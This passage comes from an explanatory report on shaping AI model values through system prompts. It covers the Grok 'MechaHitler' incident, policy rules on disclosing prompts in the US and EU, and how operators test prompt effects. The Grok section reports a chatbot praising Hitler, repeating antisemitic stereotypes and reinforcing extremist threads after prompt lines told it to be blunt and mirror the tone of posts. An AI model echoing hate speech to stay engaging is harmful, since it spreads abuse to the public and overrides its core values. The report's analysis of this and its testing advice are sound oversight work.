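The 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model, so the shifts include some random variation. A single answer also can't match a population whose members disagree, so even a perfectly informed model's answers would differ somewhat from the survey results. Like the demographic personas in earlier experiments, a nationality also gives a model less information about values than a value prompt does.

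### The Grok incident

In July 2025, a few lines in a system prompt contributed to a far worse failure by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July, Grok began to praise Hitler, repeat antisemitic stereotypes and call itself "MechaHitler", a character from a video game. NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. By that afternoon, it seemed to have stopped posting text.

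xAI explained the failure in a statement that Engadget quoted at length in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a software update had added a set of obsolete instructions to Grok's input. They stayed there for 16 hours. The company said it then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies.

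None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech. This fits the evidence that models imitate recent text, since the prompt included an instruction to match the thread even when it was full of extremist posts.

News reports at the time blamed a different line. NPR attributed the behaviour to an instruction, added the weekend before, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. Both explanations could be partly right. xAI's tests are better evidence than the timing of an edit, but xAI had an interest in the result and its statement gives no data that outsiders could check. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the prompt for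 Grok 4, released soon afterwards, contained a similar permission. This is evidence that the permission alone wasn't enough to cause the behaviour, but it is weak because Grok 4 was a new model.

Han and colleagues cite the incident as an example of how prompting for values can have unexpected results. The instructions described a style more than a value, though bluntness is close to valuing independence over conformity. Presumably nobody at xAI wanted the bluntness to go that far. A person told to speak plainly and match a customer's tone would know not to join in with a neo-Nazi, and the author of a prompt can easily assume that a model will apply the same unstated limits.

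Outsiders also could not have found the problem by reading the published prompt. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the bot repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed that episode, and an earlier one in February, on unauthorised changes to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). But the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. He blamed xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

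xAI also fixed some of its next problems by editing the prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. xAI published the prompt changes, and Willison (2025) found that they included an instruction for Grok to rely on its own independent analysis.

### System prompts in law and policy

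Governments have begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how an AI system will behave. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) compares this approach with the research. It sorts claims from 287 papers about what system prompts can achieve into eight goals. Six concern the AI system: alignment with people's values, ease of control, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two concern how to write prompts and how to audit them.

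One review of papers found claims for and against using prompts for each of eight goals. On alignment, for instance, some papers report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe output. Others report that models follow built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that a user defines. Some papers treat personas as a core use of system prompts, while one suggests that their effects may be largely random.

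The review shows that researchers disagree, but it doesn't show who is right, because Neumann and colleagues sorted claims without weighing the evidence for each. They also didn't track how claims changed over time. The papers they reviewed date from 2022 to 2025, and models improved a great deal in that period, so two papers with opposite findings may both have been correct about the models tested.

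The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

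The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. A longer, optional list includes system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In March, Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

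The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Neumann and colleagues, it expects developers of the most advanced models to write a specification that includes the model's intended principles, their order of priority and the system prompt. Evaluators should receive this document so they can compare the model's behaviour with what the developer intended.

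Neumann and colleagues warn that such policies can create a "false sense of control" if officials assume that models will follow their prompts. They criticise the American memo for not specifying how agencies should test a prompt's effects, and the European code for not requiring a record of prompt changes. The code also doesn't address the layers of instructions that different companies may add to the same model.

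The criticism is fair, but disclosure suits part of the American order. A prompt instructing a model to favour one party is direct evidence that the developer made a deliberate partisan judgement. A neutral prompt is much weaker evidence that the model is neutral, because training also shapes its answers. It is even weaker evidence that the model is truthful, which the order also requires. Disclosure is useful only if the disclosed text is what the model receives.

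Neumann and colleagues also describe a draft guide from Singapore that is closer to what the evidence supports. It proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviour, such as whether a model reveals data or blocks too much.

### Why use prompts at all?

Prompts are quick and easy to change. People can also read a prompt and object to it, but they can't read a model's values directly from its weights. Prompts often work, even when they promote a value as unpopular as power. In the best recent models, they often work even when a user gives contrary instructions.

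But these advantages also create risks. Because changing a prompt requires no retraining, xAI's faulty instructions reached the public as quickly as the company could later withdraw them. And because prompts are written in plain language, people can easily assume they know what a prompt will do.

The hardest problem is probably controlling the size of a shift. Steering has an adjustable strength, but a prompt can only specify the amount with words such as "somewhat" and "greatly", and the same words may move two models by different amounts. Models also tend to exaggerate personas, so an operator who wants a slight emphasis on ambition may get a caricature.

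The table gives a judgement on different kinds of setting, based on this evidence and the earlier experiments.

| What the operator wants | Is a prompt enough? |
|---|---|
| A language, tone or format | Usually, though it may fade in a long conversation |
| A few forbidden topics or opinions | Usually, with a model that follows system prompts well |
| A choice between two priorities, such as privacy over speed | Often, if the prompt names the actions this requires |
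| A broad value that guides unfamiliar tasks | For a push in the right direction, but not for a predictable amount |
| The values of a particular group | Only for a rough picture, and predictions usually work better than role-play |
| Better judgement about what is harmful | No, because prompts mainly change how cautious the model is |
| A limit that must never fail | No; the operator should enforce it in software, for example by not giving an agent access to payments |

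### What should an operator check?

An operator should log the full text that reaches the model, including anything the surrounding software adds, rather than only check the prompt file. xAI's update added instructions that nobody meant to use, and the agent Paul lost its persona whenever its software resumed a session.

A questionnaire mostly shows that the model has understood the prompt. To test whether the prompt changes the model's choices in real tasks, the operator should run those tasks many times with several wordings of the prompt, without the prompt, and with a prompt of similar length that names an unrelated value.

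**Cases where the value shouldn't change the answer.** The company with the honest sales assistant should test it on both faulty and sound products. If the prompt raises the share of real faults the assistant mentions from 80% to 90%, but also raises the share of sound products it criticises from 10% to 20%, the assistant has only become more negative. Discriminability is 2.12 before and after, as in the refusal example, which has the same numbers.

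The operator should repeat the tests late in long conversations, after a user has argued against the value, and with hostile text in the input. Grok's instructions might have looked harmless in a test that used only polite posts. If the value fades, restating it during the conversation may help, but the operator would then have to test the model with those reminders too.

A prompt can change a model's accuracy, refusals and obedience to formatting rules even if it mentions none of them, so the operator should measure these as well.

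The number of tests matters. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 400 runs it is about 5. Rare failures need far more. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n,

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 clean tests, the model could still fail in 1% of similar cases. For a public chatbot that writes 100,000 replies a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The operator therefore also needs to monitor real conversations and be able to restore the previous prompt quickly. The tests should be repeated whenever the prompt, the model or the software around them changes, because the same words can have a different effect on the next version.
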